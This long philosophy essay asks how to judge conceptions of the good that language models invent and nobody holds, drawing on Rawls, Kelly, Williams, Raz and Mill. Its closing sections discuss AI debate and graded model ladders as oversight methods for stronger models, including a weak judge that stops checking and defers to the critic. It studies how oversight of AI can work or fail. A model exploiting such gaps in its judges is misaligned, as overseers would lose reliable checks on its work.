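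We could score the new view against our own commitments, leaving aside for now who "we" are. The view then loses points for every familiar judgment it rejects, and a view nobody holds is likely to reject more of them than one held by millions. Beisbart and colleagues make a related point about the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. In their model, whether it is too conservative depends on the weights, and giving faithfulness more weight makes it more conservative.

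If we instead set $f$ to zero, any one-principle theory, whether "pleasure is the only good" or "pain is the only good", scores 1 if its imagined follower accepts exactly what it implies.

Asking the model to write the initial commitments of an imaginary adherent doesn't help, because the model can choose whatever commitments suit the view, which amounts to setting $f$ to zero. The model's own commitments are no better as a starting point, because they are mostly the defaults that the search was meant to avoid, and they can change when someone swaps the order of two stories.

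Daniels's background theories help a little, since people with different conceptions of the good can still agree about psychology. In the formal model, these background theories could be fixed sentences that no theory may contradict. That would rule out a view that relies on false psychology, but it wouldn't tell us whether pleasure or pain is the good.

The most promising compromise is to borrow a short list of judgments that almost nobody would give up, such as that agony is bad for the person who feels it. The list rules out views that praise pain. A view can still say unusual things about everything else, because adding new commitments doesn't make it less faithful to the list. But somebody has to decide what goes on the list, and a view might be interesting precisely because it rejects one of the items.

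### A dying child's last day

Suppose that a six-year-old girl has one day to live. She spends it at the beach with her parents and is happy all day. Nearly everyone would judge that this day made her life go better. On the invented view it did not, because the little brother and the rabbit she cared for will be looked after whether she spent the day at the beach or in bed.

A defender of the strict view can say that the day was lovely but didn't make her life as a whole go any better. This keeps the single principle but gives up the common judgment. Amending the view to count present joy as well saves the judgment but makes the theory less tidy. Suppose the strict view scores 1 for account, 1 for systematicity and 0.6 for faithfulness to ordinary judgments, and the amended view scores 1, 0.4 and 1. These numbers, like the view, are invented.

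| Weights for account, systematicity, faithfulness | Strict view | Amended view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 0.4, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.1 (Beisbart and colleagues' own runs) | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The choice of weights decides which view wins. Both views fully account for their own commitments, so the weight on account makes no difference to the gap between them, which is

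$$Z_{\text{strict}} - Z_{\text{amended}} = 0.6\,s - 0.4\,f$$

The strict view wins as long as the weight on faithfulness is less than 1.5 times the weight on systematicity. The details about the child and the beach don't determine whether it should be less. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the right weights are part of the method, vary with the topic, or are up to each person. Someone who hopes to find new views can therefore favour them by lowering the weight on faithfulness, and someone who distrusts new views can raise it. A tester who reports the ratio at which the result changes, here 1.5, at least lets readers see how much depends on the choice of weights.

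The way of measuring tidiness matters too. In the published model, a theory with $p$ principles and $n$ sentences in its content gets a systematicity score of

$$S = 1 - \left(\frac{p-1}{n}\right)^2$$

With two principles and ten sentences, the score is 0.99. If counting present joy took only one extra principle, the amended view would lose almost nothing and would win under nearly any weighting that gave some weight to faithfulness. A score of about 0.4 would take something like eight principles for nine sentences, which is too close to a list of separate judgments to be much of a theory. The actual score is probably in between, because the amended view also needs rules for how much joy makes up for how much lost continuity, and for whether a drunken evening counts as much as a day at the beach.

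The amendment also makes the view less new. Once joy counts alongside what can continue, the view looks like an objective list with one unusual item on it. A critic might then describe a prisoner who proves a beautiful theorem, tells nobody and burns the pages, and the defender might add knowledge to the list. After a dozen such cases, the view would fit ordinary judgments very well but would be hard to tell apart from the lists philosophers already defend.

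## Whether a view can be defensible with no adherents

According to the invented view, which we can call the continuity view, a person's life goes well to the extent that the things they cared for can continue without them. Even if its defender accepts the awkward verdict about the dying child and answers every other objection, the view still has no adherents, and some philosophers would count that against it.

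### Rawls on traditions of thought

Rawls (2005), in *Political Liberalism*, asks how people with irreconcilable religious and philosophical doctrines can support the same democratic constitution. His answer is limited to people whose doctrines are "reasonable". According to the summary in al-Gharbi (2016), *From Political Liberalism to Para-Liberalism*, Rawls expects such a doctrine to be more or less consistent, to provide a way to set priorities when its values conflict, and to be responsive to evidence and reason. It should also be fairly stable over time and draw on an established intellectual tradition.

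Rawls's wording is looser than the summary. He says only that a reasonable doctrine *normally* belongs to a tradition or draws on one. A newly invented view can draw on a tradition even though it does not yet belong to one. Early Christianity drew on Judaism before a Christian tradition existed. The continuity view draws on what parents and teachers have long said about making themselves unnecessary. A language model can hardly avoid drawing on some tradition, because it learned from what people had already written.

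Stability is harder to establish for an invented view. Rawls expects a doctrine to evolve slowly, for reasons that seem good by its own standards. A text without followers stays the same only because nobody revises it.

The clause about tradition is probably a proxy for how well a doctrine has been tested. A doctrine that has lasted for centuries has met many objections and awkward cases, and its followers have had time to deal with them. If that is why tradition matters, a new view starts at a disadvantage that it could overcome.

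Nussbaum (2014), in *Una revisión de "Liberalismo político" de Rawls* (the Spanish translation of a 2011 article), finds a second test in Rawls that is hard to reconcile with this list. On this test, a doctrine is reasonable only if an ethically reasonable citizen holds it. Such a citizen is prepared to respect others as equals and accept fair terms of cooperation. Nussbaum prefers purely ethical criteria, partly because many popular and fairly harmless doctrines fail the more theoretical ones.

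Taken literally, the ethical test is harder for an invented view to pass, because no citizen holds it. In one passage, Nussbaum describes reasonable doctrines as ones that respectful citizens could adopt and in fact do adopt. The continuity view meets only the first half of that description.

al-Gharbi goes further and argues that nobody's real outlook meets the theoretical criteria. People's beliefs are less systematic than philosophers suppose, and when people rank their aims on request, the ranking is a poor guide to what moves them. Someone can write down a doctrine that meets the criteria, but it will have little to do with how anyone thinks or acts. Oddly, this means that a generated view has a better chance of passing than the outlook of any actual person.

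Al-Gharbi holds that doctrines matter to political philosophy only so far as they reflect and guide people's thinking, so it would not matter if a government suppressed a doctrine that did neither. That seems nearly right about politics, because banning a view that nobody holds wrongs no current believer, though it may wrong someone who would have come to hold it.

Rawls's standard serves a different purpose from ours. He calls a doctrine politically unreasonable if it rejects the essentials of constitutional democracy, however well its supporters argue. A model might write a coherent account on which people live best under the guidance of a wise few. That account might withstand objections well enough to be defensible and still be unreasonable in Rawls's sense.

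### Whose acceptance counts

David Estlund, a later philosopher in this tradition, moved further from counting the people who actually hold a view. He argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that nobody may rule others without a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. He adds "qualified" because some objections are crazy or vicious and should not block a law. His requirement refers to points of view, and the natural reading is that a point of view can be qualified even if nobody holds it. A justification would then have to be acceptable to possible holders as well as actual ones.

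Estlund gives each qualified point of view something like a veto, so if models can write thousands of new views, each one that qualifies could make legitimate government a little harder to achieve. Estlund can reply that the new views were always possible and that a model only writes them down. He can also set strict conditions for being qualified. But someone who thinks that only the people living under a law can have a complaint against it will prefer to count only views that someone actually holds.

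In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), Jonathan Quong addresses justification to the citizens of an idealised, well-ordered liberal society, who all accept that society should be a fair system of cooperation between free and equal people. The beliefs of an actual population, such as that of Britain or Brazil today, don't determine who these citizens are. Quong therefore counts hypothetical people, but only those such a society would contain.

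On the continuity view, judging whether a view with no adherents is defensible means predicting whether people would come to hold it under free institutions. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls describes a plurality of conflicting reasonable doctrines as the normal result of such institutions. This makes it likely that some new doctrines would arise, but we can't predict which ones from his description.

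These tests determine whose beliefs a state must take into account. They don't assess the arguments for a conception of the good, which can be sound even if nobody believes their conclusion.

### An argument whose supporters have vanished

Kelly (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that whether a view is defensible does not depend on whether anyone holds it. Who holds a view can be an accident, and that accident does not affect the strength of the arguments for it.

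Kelly's main example is Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about rational choice. A very reliable predictor has put $1,000 in a clear box and either $1 million or nothing in a closed one. The million is there only if the predictor expected you to take the closed box alone. One-Boxers take only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always get the million. Two-Boxers take both, because the million is already there or it isn't, and the clear box adds $1,000 either way.

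Kelly imagines a tyrant who kills all the One-Boxers. Everyone left agrees, but their agreement is no evidence that taking both boxes is right. He then imagines a world in which everyone who has studied the problem happens to be a One-Boxer. The same arguments for taking both boxes circulate there as in our world, but nobody finds them convincing. Kelly thinks a student there who works through all the arguments should reach the same conclusion as she would in our world.

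Kelly can't name any contemporary philosopher who genuinely believes they don't know whether other people have minds. Yet philosophers still discuss the arguments for that conclusion, and nobody thinks that pointing out the lack of sceptics is a good reply. So a view that no one holds can deserve a careful answer. This doesn't show that the view is defensible, since people can take an argument seriously while expecting it to fail.

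Kelly's thought experiment holds the evidence fixed. The student reads the same arguments in both worlds, and a person learns little about Newcomb's Problem from decades of being a One-Boxer. But people who live by a conception of the good do learn about it, such as whether it brings the contentment they were promised. A world with adherents therefore contains evidence that a world without them lacks.

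Kelly illustrates a possible reply with car insurance. Insurers treat teenagers as risky because, as a group, they drive recklessly. But an insurer who knew exactly how recklessly one teenager drove would no longer need to consider her age. Similarly, someone who already has all the reasons behind an opinion may no longer need to consider the fact that somebody holds it.

Kelly doesn't regard this as decisive, and in *Peer disagreement and higher‐order evidence* (2010) he gives other people's opinions some weight alongside the evidence they rest on. Outsiders seldom have all the reasons for a conception of the good anyway. A nun can explain to a visitor why the silence is worth it, but part of her evidence is the experience of living in silence for thirty years, which the visitor lacks.

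### What the lack of adherents is evidence of

Even in the 2006 paper, Kelly allows that real defenders are useful. In practice, a view without them tends to get too little consideration, because people have blind spots and fail to imagine how strong the case for it could be. Kelly also cites thinkers, including Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who held that a diversity of opinions leads to better evidence over time.

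A defensible view has to answer the strongest objections raised against it, which is easy if no one has raised any. Critics have attacked hedonism since Plato, but the continuity view has faced only a handful of objections, so having answered them is very weak evidence that it is defensible.

Whether the lack of adherents counts against a view depends on whether people have had a proper look at it. Some made-up numbers will help. Say that one generated view in ten is defensible. When informed people examine a view, let a defensible one win at least one adherent 60% of the time and an indefensible one 20% of the time. If a view does win an adherent, the chance that it is defensible rises from 10% to

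$$\frac{0.1\times 0.6}{0.1\times 0.6+0.9\times 0.2}=25\%$$

If people examine a view and nobody accepts it, the chance that it is defensible falls from 10% to about 5%, but if nobody has examined it, the chance stays at 10%. A lack of adherents is therefore evidence against a view only once people have examined it, which they haven't yet done when a model has just written it.

The gap between 60% and 20% may be too large. Many doctrines spread because parents taught them to their children or armies imposed them. One convert who carefully compared several views is better evidence that a view is defensible than a thousand people born into it.

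Imaginary converts are much weaker evidence that a view is defensible, since we can imagine an intelligent believer in almost anything. According to *Conciliationism and Merely Possible Disagreement*, most philosophers who think we should move towards our peers' opinions give merely possible disagreement little or no weight. The paper accepts this for most cases but argues that the evil tyrant is an exception. Some abandoned views resemble that exception. The Cathars, a medieval Christian sect, disappeared after a crusade and an inquisition, so the absence of Cathars today is weak evidence of how well their view would have stood up to argument.

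### Whether a group could come to live by it

Bernard Williams approached unfamiliar outlooks by asking whether people could live by them. In an essay from the 1970s and later in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he distinguished real from notional confrontations between a group and an outlook that differs from its own. A confrontation is real if the outlook is a real option for the group, and notional otherwise.

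For Williams, an outlook is a real option for people who already live by it or could adopt it. To adopt it, they must be able to live inside it in their actual historical circumstances, keep their hold on reality and avoid deceiving themselves on a large scale. In the earlier essay, he also said that the change should make sense to them when they compare the two outlooks, so far as comparison is possible.

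The life of a medieval samurai fails this test for people today. They can admire the samurai and perhaps learn something about courage from him, but his life depended on lords, retainers and a whole social order. Williams thought that even a small band of enthusiasts could not bring that life back.

Because the definition includes outlooks that people *could* go over to, a view with no adherents can still be a real option. The continuity view looks like one, at least for people with pupils, children or a trade to pass on, and it doesn't require them to believe anything obviously false. The view that a family's life goes only as well as the life of its least knowledgeable member is more doubtful. It requires people to care how their lineage fares, and in many places extended families have little contact, though it might suit a family that has run the same farm for two centuries.

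Williams also thought it pointless to call the other outlook right or wrong in a merely notional confrontation. If so, argument can't show that an invented view is wrong when no group could live by it, because the question of its merits hardly arises. That seems too strong, because people can learn from an outlook they could never adopt. They can learn that they overvalue comfort, for example, which is one reason to keep reading Homer.

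It is hard to tell from a description whether a view is a real option. The best proof that people can live by it is that some do, and an unheld view lacks that proof by definition. Asking people whether they would be happy living by it is a poor substitute. Al-Gharbi cites psychological research that found people are fairly bad at predicting what will make them happy, how happy, and for how long.

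### Goods that need a practice

Raz's *The Practice of Value* (2001) raises the possibility that a new good doesn't exist until people have pursued it. His "special social dependence thesis" holds that some values exist only if there are, or once were, social practices that sustain them. In his favourite example, excellence in opera didn't exist before there were operas. He also finds it odd to say that Haydn, in transforming the string quartet, discovered a form of excellence that had been there unnoticed.

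Some values don't depend on social practices, such as the simple pleasure of a sensation and the beauty of a sunset. People can also be free without a practice of freedom, though freedom matters largely because it lets them pursue other things. But Raz thinks that every value that can give a life meaning depends, directly or indirectly, on social practices. Someone can find meaning in being a teacher, for example, but not in merely not being a murderer.

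On this account, a model can't create a good of this kind by describing it. For example, a model might propose "lifelong readership", in which two strangers who never meet each promise to read everything the other writes until one of them dies, and rank it above friendship. Lifelong readership might be wonderful, but until some people have done it, there are no standards for doing it well, and the model has only proposed something that might become good.

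The thesis poses less of a problem for other unheld views. A practice needs only to have existed at some point, so the excellence of Greek tragedy survives even though the practices around it have gone. A revived creed can therefore rank real goods. A new ranking of familiar goods also seems compatible with the thesis. But Raz thinks that many specific values are particular mixtures of other values, as romantic comedy mixes optimism, generosity and a good plot, so a sufficiently unusual mixture of old goods might count as a new value and need a practice of its own.

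On Raz's definition of a sustaining practice, people sustain a value if they act roughly as they would if they were aware of it, and do so because they believe that acting this way is worthwhile. They may misunderstand the value or have no name for it. A father who teaches his daughter to manage without him, and thinks this worth doing, may already be sustaining the value that the continuity view names, though he would probably say he was just being a father. A theory can therefore have no adherents even though many people practise what it recommends.

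Raz holds that some values can exist only if a practice sustains them, but that people have to find out by argument whether what a practice sustains is good, bad or worthless.

One objection is that only our access to values depends on culture, so the value of lifelong readership already exists, even if no one appreciates it yet. Raz replies that we understand what an opera or a friendship is partly by knowing what a good one is like. The art form and its standards therefore seem to come into existence together. The dispute makes little practical difference here, because on either account nobody could have enjoyed a good lifelong readership yet.

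Raz's remarks on change matter more for anyone who hopes to put a generated view into practice. He argues that revolutionary visions rarely come true as intended, because new goods take a definite shape only after many repeated actions and interactions. That shape commonly differs quite a bit from the vision that inspired it. The first followers of the continuity view might therefore end up with a view that no model wrote, and anyone defending it would have to start answering objections again.

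Raz also distinguishes judgment from simpler kinds of knowledge. John knows the bus timetable, which anyone can copy down. Jane is a good judge of wine, but she can't write out a full procedure for choosing a bottle because too many considerations affect each other. Applying a conception of the good is more like choosing wine. People pass on such knowledge largely through personal contact, so the first followers of a new view would have to learn it from its text, with nobody to ask.

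### Mill's crisis as an experiment

John Stuart Mill recommended "experiments in living", in which people try out different ways of life and others can see how they turn out. *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson 1991) treats Mill's own youth as such an experiment, a test of Bentham's hedonism.

Mill's father brought him up on Bentham's principles. Levine's *John Stuart Mill, Stoic* cites Mill's recollection that he found his purpose in 1821, when he read Bentham and decided to reform the world. He came to see his happiness as completely bound up with that aim. Five years later, at twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he wanted could happen at that instant. In *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, he recalls that the answer was a distinct "No!" and that the whole foundation of his life fell down.

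Bentham held that pleasures do not differ in quality and that any object might give rise to any pleasure. *Poetry, Pushpin and the Non-Instrumental Valuing of Nature* interprets Mill's crisis as his discovery that he was psychologically unable to live by this account. Reading Wordsworth helped him recover, and he came to think that cultivating character and feeling was essential to a good life.

Schliesser (2024), in *On Robert Owen and the History of Experiments in Living*, sets out the test that Anderson draws from Mill's case. A conception of the good should let people understand themselves in a way they find compelling, and it should explain why someone in Mill's position broke down and why he recovered. Bentham's theory failed because it gave Mill no remedy.

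Such experiments may be circular, since we seem to need a conception of the good to decide whether a life went well. Anderson's test reduces this problem. Mill was unhappy, and happiness was the good according to Bentham's theory, so he could see that something had gone wrong without borrowing a Christian or Stoic standard.

A Benthamite has several replies. Bentham said that happiness was good, not that everyone who believed this would be happy. Exhaustion from Mill's extraordinary education (he began Greek at three) might explain his crisis as well as any theory of value does. We also can't compare Mill with a similar person who was raised on Wordsworth.

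These replies weaken the case against hedonism in general more than the case against living by Bentham's version of it. If pleasures differ only in amount, a Benthamite still has to explain why poetry helped Mill when the prospect of a reformed world no longer did. Saying that poetry happened to please him more describes his recovery without explaining it. Mill remained a utilitarian, but the experiment led him to revise the account of happiness to distinguish higher pleasures from lower ones.

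Mill's case also shows what an adherent can contribute. The question he asked himself was a thought experiment that anyone could have put to him in 1821, when he would very likely have answered yes. His later answer was informative because he had spent five years living for the goal.

### What a small trial could show

Other experiments in living involve whole groups. Schliesser contrasts Anderson's reading with that of the philosopher Ryan Muldoon, who treats such experiments as collective and ongoing, a way for diverse people to discover how to live together. Robert Owen's factory village at New Lanark in Scotland is an early example. Owen improved his workers' housing, had children start work later so that they could go to school, and made a large profit. He concluded that his principles applied to all people at all times.

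Owen didn't publish his methods or data, so nobody can check how much his principles contributed. The villagers' agreement is also weak evidence for those principles, because they learned them from an early age.

A trial with adult volunteers would avoid some of this. An organiser could try the continuity view by writing to 4,000 people and asking them to live by it for a year. Perhaps 40 would agree. They would train others to take over their work, teach what they know and meet every month to discuss hard cases.

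Even this small trial could show that the view is a real option for somebody. It could also expose questions the text leaves open, such as what to do about a friendship, which nobody can hand on to a successor. If members kept reaching opposite decisions in similar cases while citing the same principle, the principle would be too vague to guide anyone. Following Anderson, the organiser could ask members to explain the good and bad parts of their year in the view's own terms.

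We would learn more from failure than from success. If 40 people who liked the idea enough to volunteer can't keep it up for a year, people who like it less probably won't either.

Success would be hard to interpret because people choose whether to join and whether to stay. Suppose 12 members leave and 21 of the 28 who stay report that their lives are going better. That is 75% of those who stayed, 53% of the 40 who started and about 0.5% of the 4,000 invited. Nobody knows how the 3,960 who declined would have fared, so the result alone is compatible with the view suiting anything from 0.5% to 99.5% of the people on the mailing list.

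Enthusiasm is another problem, since people often feel better for a while after joining a friendly group with a purpose. To control for this, the organiser could randomly assign half of the volunteers to a familiar conception, such as hedonism, with the same number of meetings. But with 20 people in each group, the success rates would have to differ by about 30 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The organiser can also assign people to act on a view but not to believe it, so a randomised trial would test the conduct a view recommends better than what it is like to hold that view.

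A year is also too short. A one-year study of the young Mill, starting in 1821, would have found him a contented Benthamite. The Israeli kibbutzim took much longer to assess one of their boldest ideas, having children sleep in communal houses instead of with their parents. The practice began in the early twentieth century, and most kibbutzim gave it up between the 1970s and the 1990s, after people who had grown up in the houses had children of their own. The founders' commitment did not predict what those people would want. This is a particular problem for the continuity view, which is largely about what happens after someone has left or died.

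### Trials with simulated people

A researcher could have language models play the 40 volunteers, or even 40,000, and simulate a decade in an afternoon, which would avoid the small sample and short duration. This would still be weaker evidence than a year with real volunteers, because real volunteers can discover something that no one had written down.

Mill was surprised to find himself answering "No!" when he asked whether achieving all the reforms he wanted would make him happy. If someone had simulated a young Benthamite using only what people had written by 1821, the most likely story might well have been about a happy reformer. A language model simulating a follower of a view no one holds has a similar limitation, because it has no diaries of real followers to draw on.

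Simulated followers also have no bodies that get tired or real marriages that can come under strain. If a model writes that a member grew bored in the fourth year, the boredom is a prediction about such communities, whereas in a real trial it would be a fact that the organiser had to explain.

Simulated people tend to be too alike and too agreeable, so a simulated village would probably contain too few misfits and look too successful. Adding more villagers wouldn't help, because 40,000 answers from one model mostly repeat the same assumptions. If the model that plays the villagers also wrote the view, the trial will tend not to reveal problems the model missed when writing it.

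On Raz's account, a sustaining practice also requires participants who believe that what they are doing is worthwhile. No amount of simulated lifelong readership would bring that good into existence unless the models playing the readers really value something.

Simulations are more useful for finding faults. One might reveal that nobody in the village has a reason to cook, or that two rules conflict when a member falls ill, and a reader can check such a fault against the text without trusting the model. To test whether simulations deserve more trust, researchers could have a model predict, before a human trial begins, how many members will leave, when and over what, and then compare its predictions with the organiser's guesses. If the model did better over several trials, each testing a new view, there would be some reason to trust its prediction for the next one.

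## Who can judge the arguments for a new view

A trial of the continuity view would take years, and nobody can run one for every view a model writes. So someone has to read the arguments first and decide which views deserve more attention.

A view's supporters usually help readers judge the arguments for it. If a critic misrepresents Stoicism, some Stoic will object. Nobody will do that for the continuity view, and the model that wrote it will argue against it if asked. Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*. The philosophers did not find models useful for critical thinking because the models lacked initiative and stable beliefs. Today's models are far more capable, but a model's defense of a view is still no sign that the view is strong.

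Fluent prose makes an argument harder to judge, because a model can write a bad step as smoothly as a good one. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* describes getting stuck on difficult passages by Claude and having no confidence that they made sense. With human authors, the commenter had always assumed that working through a hard passage would be worth the effort.

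There is also no answer key for arguments about how to live, so someone who often accepts bad ones may never find out, as they eventually would with bad proofs.

### Philosophers as judges

Philosophers are the obvious people to judge such arguments, and the small three-year study that Weinberg described gives some idea of how well they might do it. The 16 participants ranged from undergraduates to professors, according to the preprint, *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025). Each year, the participants wrote questions they thought would best distinguish people from machines. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a GPT model answered all the questions. The participants then rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them, using a rubric they had designed together.

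| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

By 2025, the model led on all six qualities in the rubric. Its lead was largest for coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest for originality (3.8 to 3.6). In interviews, however, the participants had adopted a narrower definition of genuine philosophy and denied more firmly that a model could do it. The version published in 2026, which Weinberg quotes, calls this a failure of expectation calibration, because their general beliefs about AI did not change to match their ratings.

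This could be bias, because people who see a competitor improving have a motive to change the standards. The participants insisted that originality was a human strength in the same year they gave the model higher marks for it.

It could also be learning. The participants had spent two years using the models, and some of their complaints were about faults that don't show in a single written answer. One participant attacked a model's argument about free will by drawing an absurd conclusion from its premises. The model responded by repeating its original points or bringing in an irrelevant theory. Someone who has seen this happen has good reason to ask for more than a polished answer.

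The participants' new standards can help separate the two explanations. One participant looked at whether an answer questions the premises of the question, which a rater can check without knowing who wrote the answer. Another said that real philosophical thinking comes with confusion, suffering and a commitment to life. That standard rules out machines whatever they write, so it can't help compare two generated views. Judges could agree in advance on standards that apply to the text and use only those.

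The ratings are also fairly weak evidence that the model was better. Only four of the 16 initial participants were professors, and several participants dropped out. The human writers answered randomly chosen questions, so a logician might have had to write about beauty. Meng and colleagues report no significance tests, and a lead of 0.2 on originality from about a dozen raters could easily be due to chance.

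### Whether it matters who wrote the argument

In July 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that journals should reject papers written by AI, even though a sound argument is sound whoever writes it. Readers don't have time to check everything, so they need evidence about which texts are worth reading. Publication in a good journal and authorship by an expert both provide such evidence. He thinks this would hold even if a model had produced the same words.

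Schwitzgebel also doubts that an expert can make up for a model's shortcomings by approving its draft. Experts' word choices reflect knowledge they may not know they have. When they read someone else's draft, they tend to accept words that are only approximately right.

This argument is about what to read, so it doesn't show that a generated view is less defensible. But attention is a serious constraint when a model can write a thousand views in an afternoon. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in a comment at Daily Nous, recalls talking to someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematics papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. If generated conceptions of the good had the same success rate and took an hour each to read, a philosopher would spend about 100 hours to find each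 one worth reading.

Other philosophers questioned whether the argument supports a rule for journals. Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal such as *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that the author's identity then matters much less. A commenter using the name Grumpy Logician answered that quality varies a lot even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the reviewers. When a language model generates a view, there may be nobody who has thought about it deeply.

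Eli Alshanetsky agrees that experts' word choices are valuable but objects that nobody can verify who wrote a paper. Journals would have to rely on authors' promises and editors' hunches, which would favour people the editors already trust. Matthew Braham reports that his colleagues scored between 53% and 66% on a test of spotting AI-written hotel reviews, but Sam Duncan points out that such reviews are short and formulaic.

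Braham also asked whether an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be worth reading. Kris Rhodes replied that the relevant question is whether to read a text that a computer only claims is a proof, and that mathematicians can at least check such a claim formally. Patrick Lin made a similar point about philosophy, that a debater with an AI can produce bad arguments faster than anyone can answer them.

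Writing on Leiter Reports (2026), Dan Kaufman rejects the idea that philosophy is about piling up truths and that it doesn't matter how one arrives at them. This idea is behind a question defenders of AI often ask, whether anyone would care how scientists had found a cure for cancer. If Kaufman is right, a philosopher who gets a view from a model misses part of what makes philosophy valuable. But someone deciding whether to live by the view still has to think it through, and can get that value then.

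Schwitzgebel's argument also suggests a remedy. A philosopher could study a generated view, restate it entirely in their own words and publicly recommend it as worth discussing. Other readers would then have an expert's judgment to go on, and the view would have an advocate. But while restating the view, the philosopher might make it more like something they already believed.

### Models as judges

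Models could do a first round of reading if they can tell a strong argument from a weak one. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* tests this with 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Human experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 for how central its target was to the text, how strongly it attacked that target, how correct and clear it was, and how good it was overall.

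The researchers chose to rate arguments because philosophers rarely settle whether a theory is true but often agree about which objections to it are serious. For example, an objection to utilitarianism about infinite amounts of happiness is reasonable, but it is almost irrelevant if the theory's defender has said that it covers only finite cases. Raters can agree on that whether or not they are utilitarians.

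The researchers scored a model by comparing its ratings of critiques of the same text with the ratings given by their main rater, Emery Cooper. If Cooper gave two critiques 0.9 and 0.3, the model lost 0.6 points for preferring the one Cooper rated lower and 0.3 for rating them equally. Mistakes about critiques that Cooper rated nearly equally therefore lowered the score very little.

GPT-5 did best, with an average loss of 0.080, followed by o3-pro with 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.090. Random ratings lost 0.173. Since a random judge gets half of the comparisons wrong, GPT-5's error rate, with large mistakes counting for more, was about

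$$0.5\times\frac{0.080}{0.173}\approx 23\%$$

GPT-4o scored about 42%, and the smallest models did no better than chance. All these models date from August 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably better.

In a typical failure, Claude Opus 4 gave an overall score of 0.9 to a critique that the human raters scored between 0 and 0.05. The critique was of an argument from the dataset that is supposed to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. The critique was that the argument fails because its first premise already contains an "ought". But that premise is only a claim about what Aunt Dahlia believes. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do.

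Opus 4 called the supposed mistake a well-known fallacy, and it seems to have recognised a familiar objection without checking whether it applied. A new view could easily be misjudged in the same way. For example, the continuity view is about what makes a life go well and doesn't tell anyone to kill, but a critic might call it a form of consequentialism and raise the standard objection that it has trouble with trolley cases, in which killing one person saves five.

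Extra reasoning did not reliably help. It slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.1's loss, from 0.090 to 0.086, but increased Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. The researchers suspect that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill does not carry over. Putting worked examples in the prompt helped models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of the mistakes.

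Human raters agreed with each other more than with GPT-5. On a combined measure of all the ratings, Caspar Oesterheld's differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, while GPT-5's differed by 0.208. Four raters also rated the same 52 critiques, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements, and reduced nearly all of the large ones to 0.3 or less. In one case, they largely agreed on a critique's strength despite holding opposite views about its conclusion.

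This suggests that people can assess the case for a view they reject. But the raters were a small group who worked on the same project, and philosophers from different traditions might agree much less.

A new view would also be harder to rate than most of the texts in the dataset. The biggest source of lasting disagreement was how to interpret a text or critique, and another was whether the author had already taken an objection into account. Centuries of discussion help to settle such questions about hedonism, but nobody has discussed what the continuity view means by "cared for". A longer statement of the view, with definitions and replies to the obvious objections, would help the raters.

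Model judges may also favour other models' writing, as they seemed to in the study of moral dilemmas. If a model judges the arguments for a generated view, people should also rate a sample of them, along with some arguments written by humans.

### An advocate and a critic

Since a new view has no supporters, a researcher could assign one model to defend it and another to attack it, then let a judge decide. Researchers have proposed this kind of debate for supervising AI systems that know more than people do. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested it on programming problems and visual logic puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A strong model gave an answer and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the researchers ran a version with no critic.

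Adding the critic helped in three of the five pairs of models tested, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points. The score gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, and much of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. On the logic puzzles, hearing only the advocate helped judges recognise right answers but also made them accept more wrong ones. Giving a new view an advocate and no critic could therefore do more harm than good.

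The critics helped when they were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what they said. The researchers reviewed correct verdicts from one of the two pairs that did not improve, and found that the judge checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of them without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It had started to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

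Elasky and colleagues tested only questions with known answers, and they say it remains to be seen whether the result carries over to other questions. It probably carries over to one part of the task, checking what a view implies. Suppose a critic says that, on the continuity view, a dying child's happy last day at the beach did not make her life go better. A judge can check that by reading the view. But the critic and the advocate can still disagree about whether that verdict is unacceptable, and the judge can't settle that by looking something up.

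Testing in advance whether a critic is good enough is also hard, because it requires questions with known answers. Researchers could create some by deliberately damaging a well-argued text, for example by deleting the reply to an objection or inserting a contradiction. They could then check whether the judge notices the fault more often with the critic's help. This would measure how well the critic finds faults that someone knows how to plant, which are probably easier to find than others.

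### A ladder of graders

Even a good human judge may not be able to follow the best arguments of future models. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay by Bentham's Bulldog that Forethought published in August 2026, describes a way around this. Human philosophers would grade models on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with them, and developers would use the grades to train better models. Those models would then grade the next generation, and so on.

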